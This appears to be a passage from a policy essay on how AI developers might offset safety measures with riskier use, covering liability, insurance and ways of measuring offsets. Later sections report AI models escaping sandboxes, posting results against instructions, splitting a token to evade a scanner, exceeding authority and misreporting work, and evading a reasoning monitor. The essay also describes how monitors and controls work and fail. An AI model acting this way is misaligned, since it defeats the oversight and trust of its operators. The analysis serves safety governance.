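If the company counts both monitors, it uses up the whole gain from the second and breaks the limit as soon as that monitor fails. Counting only the first keeps the gain as a margin, which also covers mistakes about the first monitor. For example, if the first monitor catches only 80 percent, 40 actions get past it and the second monitor reduces them to 20.

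Aviation regulators do this with reverse thrust, which uses an airliner's engines to help slow it down. US rules don't count it when calculating how much runway an airliner needs to abandon a takeoff on a dry runway. Pilots know about reverse thrust and use it, but the airline can't rely on it to justify a heavier load. The rules do allow airlines to count it on wet runways, which shows that regulators can give up such a margin where they think the case is strong enough.

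This is better than secrecy because outsiders can still test the safeguard and rivals can copy it. It suits safeguards whose benefit is real but hard to measure. However, the company gives up some useful work, since it could have allowed 400 attempts if both monitors were reliable.

The company also gets no extra permitted use for adding a second monitor, so it may not buy one, or may switch it off to save computing power. A regulator can prevent the company from switching it off by making the monitor a condition of approval. If the company later wants the second monitor to count toward its permitted use, it should have to apply for a wider scope. The rule also limits only the number of attempts, so engineers who know two monitors are running may still skim the approvals.

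## Keeping developers financially exposed to the remaining risk

When the coding agent's company takes on more work, it keeps the extra profit, while much of the extra harm falls on other people, such as patients whose records the agent deletes. Courts can correct this by making the company pay for the harm. Whether that discourages the company from offsetting safety measures with riskier behavior depends mainly on what victims have to prove and whether the company has enough money to pay them.

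### Negligence and strict liability

A company pays for harm under a *negligence* rule only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under *strict liability* it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that the two rules differ most in their effect on how much of a risky activity people do. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for the accidents he causes, so liability gives him no reason to drive fewer miles.

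Suppose courts accept a monitor that catches 90 percent of an AI agent's harmful actions as reasonable care, and each one it misses does $100,000 of harm to outsiders. If the company uses the agent more, and harmful attempts rise from 100 a year to 500, 40 more get through and do $4 million of harm. The company expects to earn $3 million from the added use. Under negligence it owes nothing for the harm, so it expands. Under strict liability it would have to pay the $4 million and would lose $1 million by expanding, so it doesn't. If the added use earned $6 million, the company would expand under either rule.

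Negligence law can still restrain some kinds of wider use. A court might find the company careless for letting the agent change live systems overnight with no engineer on duty. But a court is unlikely to say that a company with good safeguards should have had fewer customers, because the judge would have to decide how much business the company should have done.

Strict liability also gives the company a reason to do better than the accepted standard. At 500 attempts, a monitor that catches 95 percent would stop 25 more harmful actions and save $2.5 million in damages. Under negligence, a company that already meets the standard saves nothing by buying the better monitor, unless courts raise the standard, as they sometimes do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a US court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver. Most tugboats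 had none, but the court reasoned that a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved.

According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), US developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to people they foreseeably endanger. Strict liability applies to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Courts could conceivably add frontier AI to the list, but they rarely expand it, and they usually don't apply this kind of strict liability to a manufacturer that has already sold the dangerous object. For most harms, US developers therefore probably face something close to the negligence rule, which does little to discourage them from expanding.

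### Adding damages to the model

Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* leaves damages out of its model of a single developer, but they are easy to add. The extension below is not Trammell's. The catastrophe now has to be one that the developer and the courts survive, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals, and "survival" means avoiding it. Let L be the damages the developer pays afterwards, on the same scale as its benefit. The developer then picks the C that maximizes

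e^(−C/S) · (C + k) − (1 − e^(−C/S)) · L

This is the same as e^(−C/S) · (C + k + L) − L. The final L doesn't depend on C, so damages have the same effect as adding L to k, and the developer chooses

C = S − k − L

With k = 1, this gives the following results.

| Safety work (S) | Damages (L) | Capability (C) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 78% |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | 42% |
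| 8 | 2 | 5 | 54% |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 88% |

When safety work (S) is 4, damages of 2 raise survival from 47 percent to 78 percent. But when safety work doubles to 8, the developer increases its capability from 1 to 5, and survival falls to 54 percent. Liability lowers the risk at each level of safety work, but it doesn't stop the developer from offsetting additional safety work with greater capability.

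Liability even makes the offset larger in percentage terms. With damages of 2, doubling safety work would have raised survival by 10 points if capability had stayed the same. Survival instead falls by 24 points, an offset of about 335 percent, compared with about 126 percent without damages. Liability makes the developer more cautious, so it has more caution to relax when safety improves. Survival is still higher with damages, at 54 percent compared with 42.

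To keep the whole gain, damages would have to rise from 2 to 6 as safety work doubled. Courts have no reason to raise them, since the catastrophe would do no more harm than before. If damages (L) already equal the full harm to other people, the developer takes extra risk only when the benefit is worth more than the expected harm. Some people would accept that trade, but anyone who wouldn't also needs a risk ceiling.

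### Developers that can't pay

A developer that owes damages of 6 but can pay only 2 behaves as if L were 2. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how people and companies behave when they can't pay in full for the harm they might cause.

Suppose a developer has $4 billion, and its models have a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does $20 billion of harm. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, so it is well worth buying. But under strict liability the developer can lose at most $4 billion, so the safeguard reduces its expected losses by only $20 million a year, and the developer doesn't buy it.

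Negligence works better here. If a court would find the developer negligent only if it lacked the safeguard, buying the safeguard removes the developer's whole expected loss of $40 million a year, so the developer buys it. Shavell found more generally that companies with too little money to take proper care under strict liability may still do so under negligence. Once this developer has the safeguard, however, it can double its use without owing anything under negligence. A government could get both benefits by imposing strict liability for the harm and requiring the most important safeguards.

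A developer can also make itself judgment proof on purpose by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Victims may then be unable to collect damages, so the law has to hold the parent company liable too.

How many AI developers have this problem depends on the size of the disaster. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a sudden $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He thought that many startups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise the money from investors. Both companies have since grown a great deal. Trout put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion, and Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that it had passed $65 billion. The leading developers may now be able to pay $20 billion, but a $1 trillion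 disaster would bankrupt most of them.

### The Future of Life Institute's bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI, published a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. According to the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the rule would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The harm would have to include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

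These thresholds apply to the harm from a single event or the total over any 12 months, which makes the bill more useful against an offset. If a developer's agents each did a little damage, the total could stay below $1 billion a year with few users and exceed it with many. But a developer whose agents did $900 million of damage in a year would still face only the existing rules, so a developer could expand a good deal before the new one applied.

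The bill would keep developers from pushing the cost onto others. It would void contracts that make a customer cover the developer's damages, and it would bar developers from defending themselves by claiming that the model "acted on its own". If several developers had contributed to a model, a victim could claim the full amount from any of them. A developer that published a model's files would stay liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. That should make developers think more carefully before publishing, although it can't make them withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied.

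The summary lists no requirement to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of money. A startup with $500 million would therefore be liable for the full cost of a $20 billion disaster but could pay only 2.5 percent of it.

### Punitive damages after smaller accidents

Nobody can collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the developer or kills everyone. In his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposed that when the same kind of failure causes a smaller accident, courts should also make the developer pay for the risk of such a disaster. The developer would pay this amount, called *punitive damages*, on top of compensation for the victims' losses.

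Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. It also carries a 10 percent chance of a related accident that does $50 million of damage. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, this adds $1 billion to what the developer expects to pay, the same as the expected harm from the disaster. If the developer then doubles the model's use and both chances double, its expected payment also doubles.

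The Hugging Face breach would have been a natural case for this rule, because it probably did little harm compared with the danger it revealed. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and two juries could easily differ by a factor of 100. US courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The award in the example is 200 times the loss, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the victims' losses would rarely be constitutional.

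The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first. Bugs in a coding agent probably cause many small accidents for each large one, but there may be none before a model helps someone build a biological weapon. A developer that can't pay $10 billion is still judgment proof, so Weil also wants compulsory insurance.

### How insurance changes what a developer pays

Insurance makes sure victims are compensated, but it can remove the developer's reason to be careful. This is an example of *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay for the loss. How much moral hazard insurance creates depends on what the insurer charges for.

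The table shows a developer with $2 billion whose models have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $20 billion accident. Doubling the models' use doubles that chance and adds $200 million a year of expected harm. The figures leave out the insurer's costs and profit.

| Arrangement | Expected yearly cost now | After use doubles | Charge for doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $20 million | $40 million | $20 million |
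| Full insurance, fixed premium | $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| Developer pays the first $2 billion, fixed premium for the rest | $200 million | $220 million | $20 million |
| Full insurance, premium follows use | $200 million | $400 million | $200 million |

Full insurance at a fixed premium makes riskier behavior cheaper for a developer than having no insurance does. Weil favors a third arrangement, in which the insurer pays only after the developer has lost everything it has. This preserves the developer's existing caution without adding to it. Only a premium that rises with use charges the developer for all of the added harm.

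Insurers can measure use fairly easily from revenue, users or tasks, but they find it harder to tell how careful a developer is. If the developer in the last row kept its use the same but dropped a safeguard, and the risk doubled, the premium would stay at $200 million unless the insurer noticed. Insurers therefore inspect customers and may refuse to cover one that lacks a particular protection. Cyber insurers, for example, often require companies to have a second login step besides a password.

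Coverage limits and exclusions leave some of the risk with the developer. If the policy excludes attacks on power grids, the developer has to pay for the damage itself. That restores its caution only if it has enough money to pay. This developer couldn't cover a $20 billion blackout, so for that loss it is in the same position as in the first row of the table.

In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful when insurers can observe their care and less careful when insurers can't. When insurers can't, it may be better to require companies to hold enough money to pay for the harm themselves. A developer with $20 billion of its own at stake has good reason to be careful even if nobody inspects it. But a minimum of that size would shut out small developers, including careful ones whose products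 would do more good than harm.

### Insurers' record as regulators

Trout collects cases in which insurance made people safer and others in which it made them more dangerous. In a US study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and they became about 30 percent safer still. Other research found strong evidence that drivers take more risk once they have insurance. Drivers in both groups had insurance, or had just bought it, so the monitoring seems to explain the different results.

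Pollution insurance has had similarly mixed effects. It sometimes made companies less careful about small, frequent leaks, but it seems to have reduced harm from catastrophic risks such as oil spills. An insurer can absorb a few small claims and raise the premium later, but one very large claim could ruin it, so it has more reason to inspect for catastrophic risks beforehand. Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that after Texas made oil and gas producers buy insurance for environmental damage, production moved from the smallest companies to larger ones and pollution problems declined. This is the best evidence here on how insurance requirements affect activity, because the rule changed who drilled as well as how carefully they did it.

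Insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid lawsuits. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who kept damaging information about breaches secret, and on employment insurers that coached companies on how not to get sued. Strict liability leaves less room for this, since a company can't escape damages by making itself look careful. Strict liability matters even more if one insurer covers the whole industry. Under a negligence rule, that insurer might oppose a better safeguard, because once some developers used it, courts could find the others careless for not having it.

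### Compulsory insurance for frontier developers

Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI safer, but only if the government requires the right kind. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that sells AI insurance, though he says it did not pay for the research. His main recommendation would send the business to a new industry-owned insurer, which makes the conflict of interest less worrying.

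He expects little from a rule that makes thousands of companies buy $100 million of cover for ordinary accidents. Insurers would spend little effort on each customer and exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would use *captives*, insurance companies they own, and a captive is unlikely to block a risky launch by its parent. He would instead require only the few leading developers to buy cover, at least $2 billion each, for named catastrophes that the insurer couldn't exclude. He would also ban captives.

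Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of this risk for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout, and that few would go much beyond $500 million. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. The leading developers can afford that, but insurers may not be willing to sell them that much. Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make existing insurers offer the cover jointly if the developers don't form one.

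Critics doubt that insurers can price the risk of a technology that changes fast. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that cyber insurers have struggled even to tell careful companies from careless ones. But they accept that insurers can base premiums on a company's size and line of business. Premiums that simple may still help prevent an offset. A premium based only on the number of tasks an agent performs wouldn't reward a better monitor, but it would rise when the company expanded the agent's use.

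### The insurance market now

At the end of 2025, nobody sold this kind of cover on a large scale. According to Trout, developers' ordinary policies probably covered most accidents seen so far, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information. But those policies almost always excluded warlike acts, radiation and failures of critical infrastructure, and their limits were far below the cost of a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower.

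Many older insurance policies didn't mention AI, which left it unclear whether they covered it. Insurers have begun to exclude it explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI in 2025. Other companies, including startups such as Armilla and Testudo and the large reinsurer Munich Re, were selling separate AI policies, but these were for small and medium-sized accidents. Separating AI from general insurance should at least let insurers charge customers more as they use more AI, which is difficult when a single premium covers everything a customer does.

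### Shared cover in the nuclear industry

Private insurers refused to cover the first American nuclear power stations until the government intervened. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, each operator buys as much private insurance as it can get, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators share the excess, up to about $160 million per reactor. Together, the two layers cap the operators' liability at about $16 billion. Kierans and colleagues point out that this cap limits what the industry pays but not the damage an accident can do. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ten times the American cap.

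Premiums in the private layer reflect risk fairly directly. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on this cover, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and adjusts each premium for what they find. In the shared layer, operators pay only after one of them has an accident, so each has some reason to worry about the others' mistakes. According to Trout, however, they did little about those mistakes until the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which happened even though the plant was insured.

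After that accident, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members. In one case, the institute got a plant owner's two top executives fired by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers this an unusually successful example of an industry regulating itself, but says it depends on the government's power to revoke a license.

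An AI pool would need to charge each developer for its own risk. If five developers split the cost equally and one doubles the use of its AI, adding $200 million a year in expected harm, it pays only $40 million of that and its rivals pay the rest. Each developer then has a reason to expand at the others' expense. Basing contributions on use would fix this, and members would have good reason to check one another's usage figures.

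### Catastrophe bonds

With a *catastrophe bond*, investors put up the money before a disaster. They might place $500 million in a trust for three years in return for high interest. The trust pays out the money if a specified disaster occurs and otherwise returns it to the investors. Insurers mostly use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and Google's parent company has used one to cover earthquake damage.

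A government could require AI developers to pay for such bonds. If investors thought there was a 2 percent chance a year of losing their money, they would want at least $10 million a year above ordinary interest, which would give the public a rough estimate of the risk. The money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt. But a three-year bond at a fixed rate lets the developer double its use in the first month at no extra cost. Yearly bonds, or an interest rate that rises with use, would largely prevent this.

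The bond also has to define the disaster precisely. An earthquake bond can use magnitude as its trigger, but investors could argue for years about whether an AI model caused an epidemic. Investors may also charge too little if they cannot judge a developer's safeguards, so they would need an independent verifier's report as much as an insurer would.

### Proving who caused the harm

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a victim still has to show that the developer's model caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that the criminal used AI, let alone which developer's model it was. Some harms, such as a flood of false stories before an election, have no single victim who could sue.

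This brings back some of the incentive to expand, as legal protection for audited developers would. If victims of the coding agent can trace only a quarter of its harmful actions, the expansion that earns $3 million costs the company only $1 million in damages. Courts could multiply the damages in the traced cases by four, or assume that the agent was to blame whenever the company failed to keep logs. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made such cases easier to prove, but abandoned it in early 2025.

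### Payment years later

Lawsuits over a major accident can take a decade or more. At 10 percent interest, $20 billion due in ten years is worth $7.7 billion today. It is worth only about $1.5 billion to a startup in a close race that would rather have a dollar now than $1.30 next year. The executives who approved the expansion may also have left by the time a case ends. Insurance premiums mostly avoid these problems because the developer pays them in the year it takes the risk. But an underwriter can also win customers with low prices and leave the claims to a successor.

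### Governments that pay instead

A developer may also expect the government to rescue it. Japanese law made Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, liable without limit even if it was not at fault. After the disaster, the government created a fund to help Tepco pay the victims and took control of the company to keep it running. The shareholders lost most of their money, so they did bear some of the risk, but taxpayers took on much of it. Governments increasingly treat leading AI companies as vital to national security, and might rescue them too.

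Some government help is unavoidable, because no insurer can cover the worst cases. All US property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion to pay every kind of claim. Since the government would be the insurer of last resort, Trout suggests that it charge developers premiums in advance, based on their risk. He criticizes the American fund for oil spills, which gets most of its money from a flat tax per barrel, because careful and careless companies pay the same rate. But companies do pay more tax when they ship more oil, so a similar charge on AI use would discourage at least some expansion. It would also be easy to collect, though it should be higher for more dangerous models.

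### Developers that fear losing the race

Trout had expected the main problem in frontier AI to be that developers couldn't pay damages, but he changed his mind. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Both are in a race that they believe could decide the future of humanity. A startup that falls behind may also close within a year or two, long before most lawsuits would reach a verdict.

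In the extended model, such a developer has a negative k because it thinks having no system of its own is worse than the catastrophe. With k = −2 and S = 4, it chooses C = 6, and survival is 22 percent. Damages of 2 raise survival to 37 percent for this developer, but to 78 percent for a developer with k = 1. The developer with k = −2 would have to face damages of 5 to reach 78 percent.

Liability therefore has the least effect on the developers that most need restraint, and it can't replace limits that apply before an accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one. Compulsory insurance falls between the two, because an insurer can stop a launch by refusing to cover it. If every developer in the market needs the same cover, a careful one also loses less ground by waiting for it, at least to rivals in countries with the rule.

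## Measuring afterwards whether the gain was kept

An insurer setting next year's premium needs to know whether last year's safeguard made its customer any safer. Once the safeguard has been running for a while, the insurer can calculate the offset directly:

offset = (actual harm − harm expected at unchanged behavior) ÷ (reduction expected at unchanged behavior)

Suppose customers run a coding agent for a million hours a month, and it causes 10 incidents in that time. A monitor cuts the rate to 2 per million hours. If nobody changed their behavior, there would be 2 incidents a month, a reduction of 8. But customers triple their use, so there are 6, and the offset is (6 − 2)/8, or 50 percent. If they also give the agent broader permissions, which double the rate to 4 per million hours, there are 12 incidents and the offset is (12 − 2)/8, or 125 percent.

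The formula measures harm, so the severity of each incident counts too. If each of the 6 incidents does twice as much damage as before, the offset is again 125 percent.

### How much of the growth the monitor caused

Some of the growth might have happened anyway, as with building behind a levee, so "unchanged behavior" should mean what customers would have done without the monitor. The table shows how much this choice of baseline matters.

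| Monthly use without the monitor | Incidents without it | Incidents with it at the same use | Offset if there are 6 | Offset if there are 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million hours | 10 | 2 | 50% | 125% |
| 2 million hours | 20 | 4 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 3 million hours | 30 | 6 | 0% | 25% |

With 12 incidents, the offset could be from 25 to 125 percent, depending on a growth rate that nobody observed. The company should also publish the total number of incidents, because it rose from 10 to 12 in every row. The offset helps in judging the monitor, but a patient whose records the agent deleted will care more about the total.

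Overrating the safeguard can look like an offset. If the true rate with the monitor was 4 incidents a month from the start, at unchanged use, the formula would give an offset of 25 percent although nobody had taken more risk. Auditors need to recheck the monitor's catch rate on the original kind of work before concluding that customers took more risk.

The other is finding more of the incidents. Suppose the company had noticed only 5 of the original 10. It would expect 1 incident with the monitor in place, and if the monitor then revealed all 6 that happened, the apparent offset would be 125 percent instead of 50. This is a serious problem for AI because developers have found some of their worst incidents months late. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest incident Anthropic had reported by then, from April 2026, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic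 later found one from January that it had missed in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts. It then searched roughly 481 million. A company should count incidents by the date they happened and run its new monitor over the old logs, so that both periods get the same scrutiny.

Chance also affects the estimate. Six incidents in one month are statistically consistent with a long-run average of about 2 to 13 a month, so the offset estimated at 50 percent could be anywhere from close to zero to well above 100 percent. After a year at the same pace, with 72 incidents, the range narrows to 34 to 69 percent.

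### What to record beforehand

A company can't reconstruct most of this later, so it should start recording before it introduces the safeguard.

| Record | For the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Hours of use | Agent-hours a month, by customer and type of task |
| Permissions | What the agent can read, change and delete |
| Autonomy | How long it works before a person checks it |
| Human review | Share of actions that engineers read, and minutes spent on each |
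| Testing time | Days of testing before each new version |
| Other safeguards | Spending on backups, security staff and outside testers |
| Near misses | Harmful actions that something stopped or that failed by luck |

The company should also write down how much growth it expects without the safeguard and give that forecast to an outside verifier, because the sales team will tend to remember the growth afterwards as inevitable.

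METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a partial precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risks from agents used inside the companies. The assessment covered one month and preceded the companies' safety changes that summer. If METR collected the same records every year, along with hours of use and permissions, outsiders could begin to see what developers do with better safeguards.

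### Comparison groups

The best way to measure how much growth a safeguard causes is to introduce it to different groups at different times, in random order. Researchers in the Gambia introduced hepatitis B vaccination this way from 1986, adding one vaccination team at a time over about four years.

The coding agent's developer could give the monitor to a third of its customers in January, another third in April and the rest in July. If use had tripled in the first group by the end of March but only doubled among customers still waiting, the difference would be due to the monitor, and the second row of the first table would apply. Each later group gives another comparison, which helps separate the monitor's effect from other causes, such as a popular new version of the agent.

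Customers waiting for the monitor go without its protection, which is hard to justify if the developer could protect everyone at once. The developer could instead give everyone the monitor and stagger permission to use the agent more widely. That would measure how much wider permissions raise the incident rate, but not how customers respond to the monitor. Customers who know the monitor is coming may also become less careful before they get it, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it should.

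Comparing customers also can't show how the developer itself responded. If the developer releases a stronger model because the monitor is in place, every group of customers gets that model. There are too few frontier developers for a good comparison between companies, and they react to one another. For release decisions, the written forecast is probably the best evidence available, particularly if it lists the models that the developer would have withheld without the safeguard.

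### Leading indicators for rare disasters

Comparing outcomes before and after a safeguard doesn't work for a catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, because there would almost certainly be none in either period, even if the offset were 500 percent. A developer therefore has to track things that change before a disaster, such as models' attempts to escape a test environment, the permissions models are given, and how quickly staff respond to alerts.

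A developer can also test a new model in the situation that led to an old incident. In a simulated version of one of its incidents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If those rates held in real work, the newer models would take such actions as often as Claude Mythos 5 did once people put them in such situations about 2.7 times as often. Anthropic is cautious about how far the result generalizes, because the newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

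Near misses are a good indicator only if the monitor detects them. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact, and it would have missed the real Mythos 5 incident because the model kept reasoning that it was in a simulation. A developer relying on that monitor alone would have recorded no incidents that month.

Response times are easier to check. On September 20, an OpenAI model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach a public chatbot. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the run continued for about another two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an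 activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If this alert was top-priority, they took about five times as long as allowed. OpenAI's newer control can stop research models within 35 seconds of an order, but it doesn't shorten the time people take to give the order.

### A long-running model returns to use

OpenAI's actions in 2026 are the best-documented test of the measure, although the company has not published enough to calculate an offset. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted its results on a public website despite being told to post them only on Slack. In another task, it split a login token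 in two to get it past a scanner.

OpenAI paused access, built tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. One of the missed actions was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on that machine if it hadn't timed out. A developer looking for early warnings should rate such a near miss by what it could have done.

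OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over several weeks. This does not show whether the safety gain was kept or offset. Nobody was using the model during the pause, so there was no harm for the safeguards to reduce and the formula would divide by zero. All of the risk after the restart is new compared with the pause. It may well be lower than during the earlier limited use, but OpenAI gives no hours of use or incident rates for either period of use.

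If OpenAI now widens access, the rate at which users override the monitor is worth tracking. Users can continue a paused session if they decide the alarm was false, and OpenAI has been adjusting the system to interrupt them less. OpenAI says these adjustments have not weakened the safeguards. Repeating the replay tests after each adjustment could confirm this.

### OpenAI's training pauses

A pause removes risk only while it lasts, and the developer may work faster afterwards to catch up. Whether the pause has a lasting benefit depends on what the developer changed before restarting and what it did next.

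After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued. OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes, cut network connections, extended its monitoring and required better evidence that models were behaving as intended. It restarted its largest run on August 28.

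OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI said that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough to release it. By using better safeguards to justify releasing a more dangerous model, the company gave up at least part of the safety gain. It kept part of the gain by restricting the most advanced hacking functions to a small group.

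In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Sol refused 59 percent of requests and Astra 91.5 percent, so the share not refused fell from 41 to 8.5 percent. That gain would be lost if Astra's greater ability and wider use multiplied the danger by about 4.8. OpenAI has not published an estimate of that multiple, so it is unclear how much of the gain was kept.

Tests of Astra's own behavior have given mixed results. When OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. A reviewer who saw only one of these results could draw the wrong conclusion about the release.

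The September escape led OpenAI to pause a second time, halting training and tests of the most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had left some services connected for uses such as logging and authentication, and that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them.

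OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and restarted training on October 1 without live internet access. Models in training now browse a stored copy of web pages. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a safety gain that was kept, because OpenAI improved its safeguards and narrowed the models' permissions at the same time. The case would be even clearer if OpenAI had reported how much training it did before and after the restart.

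The gain may not last. OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI didn't say what those safeguards would be. Outsiders also haven't confirmed all the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

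### Anthropic's pauses

In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune). The statements may be compatible, since the pause covered only the riskier training environments, but they show that outsiders can infer little from what a company says about pausing.

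Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the precautions Anthropic took before restarting each paused activity. For its internal hacking tests, Anthropic added a program that blocks escape attempts before they take effect, and moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes. It required outside testers to agree to similar precautions. It then resumed most reinforcement learning with a modified version of the program, but left some high-risk environments paused until a person could review them or a better version was ready.

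Restarting piece by piece is a good way to keep a gain, and Anthropic kept it in the environments that stayed closed. We can't tell whether it kept the gain in the environments that reopened, because it didn't say how much training it did in them before and after the closure.

An earlier episode at Anthropic is more informative. The company had improved its checks on training environments from a few automated classifiers to a review of every environment. But by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers were dismissing some correct warnings as false alarms. In April it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems. Anthropic would probably have wanted more environments even without the better checks, so most of the lost gain may not count as an offset. The reviewers' carelessness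 would count if it came from relying on the new system.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less likely to give up on hard tasks, but it more often exceeded its authority and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

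This counts as keeping the gain, at least for customers. They stayed with GPT-6 Astra, whose safeguards OpenAI had just strengthened, instead of getting a more persistent model that was harder to keep within bounds. To do this, OpenAI gave up a planned launch the day before its developer conference.

But OpenAI has kept the underlying model for further training toward later GPT-6 models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The next improvement in its safeguards may allow OpenAI to release a successor.

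### The computing cost of monitoring

OpenAI's monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing used for monitored work, which Constantin overstated as a fifth of the machine. The monitor uses 20 units of computing for every 100 units of monitored work, so it takes a sixth of the total for that work and nothing from work that isn't monitored.

The monitor's cost doesn't show whether the safety gain was kept, because it measures effort and not harm, but it can affect the offset. If the coding agent's developer had a fixed computing budget, paying for the monitor would cut the agent's hours by 17 percent. Incidents would then fall from 10 to about 1.7 instead of 2, an offset of minus 4 percent. A developer that buys more computing power would not get this small extra reduction. If the monitor's cost per unit of work later falls, outsiders should find out whether the monitor became more efficient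 or the developer is checking less.

### When the reading is high

A company that has just measured a high offset will be under pressure to explain it away, so it should decide before measuring how it will respond. The simplest response is to return automatically to the last operating scope that a reviewer approved. The company could widen the scope again only after a new review.

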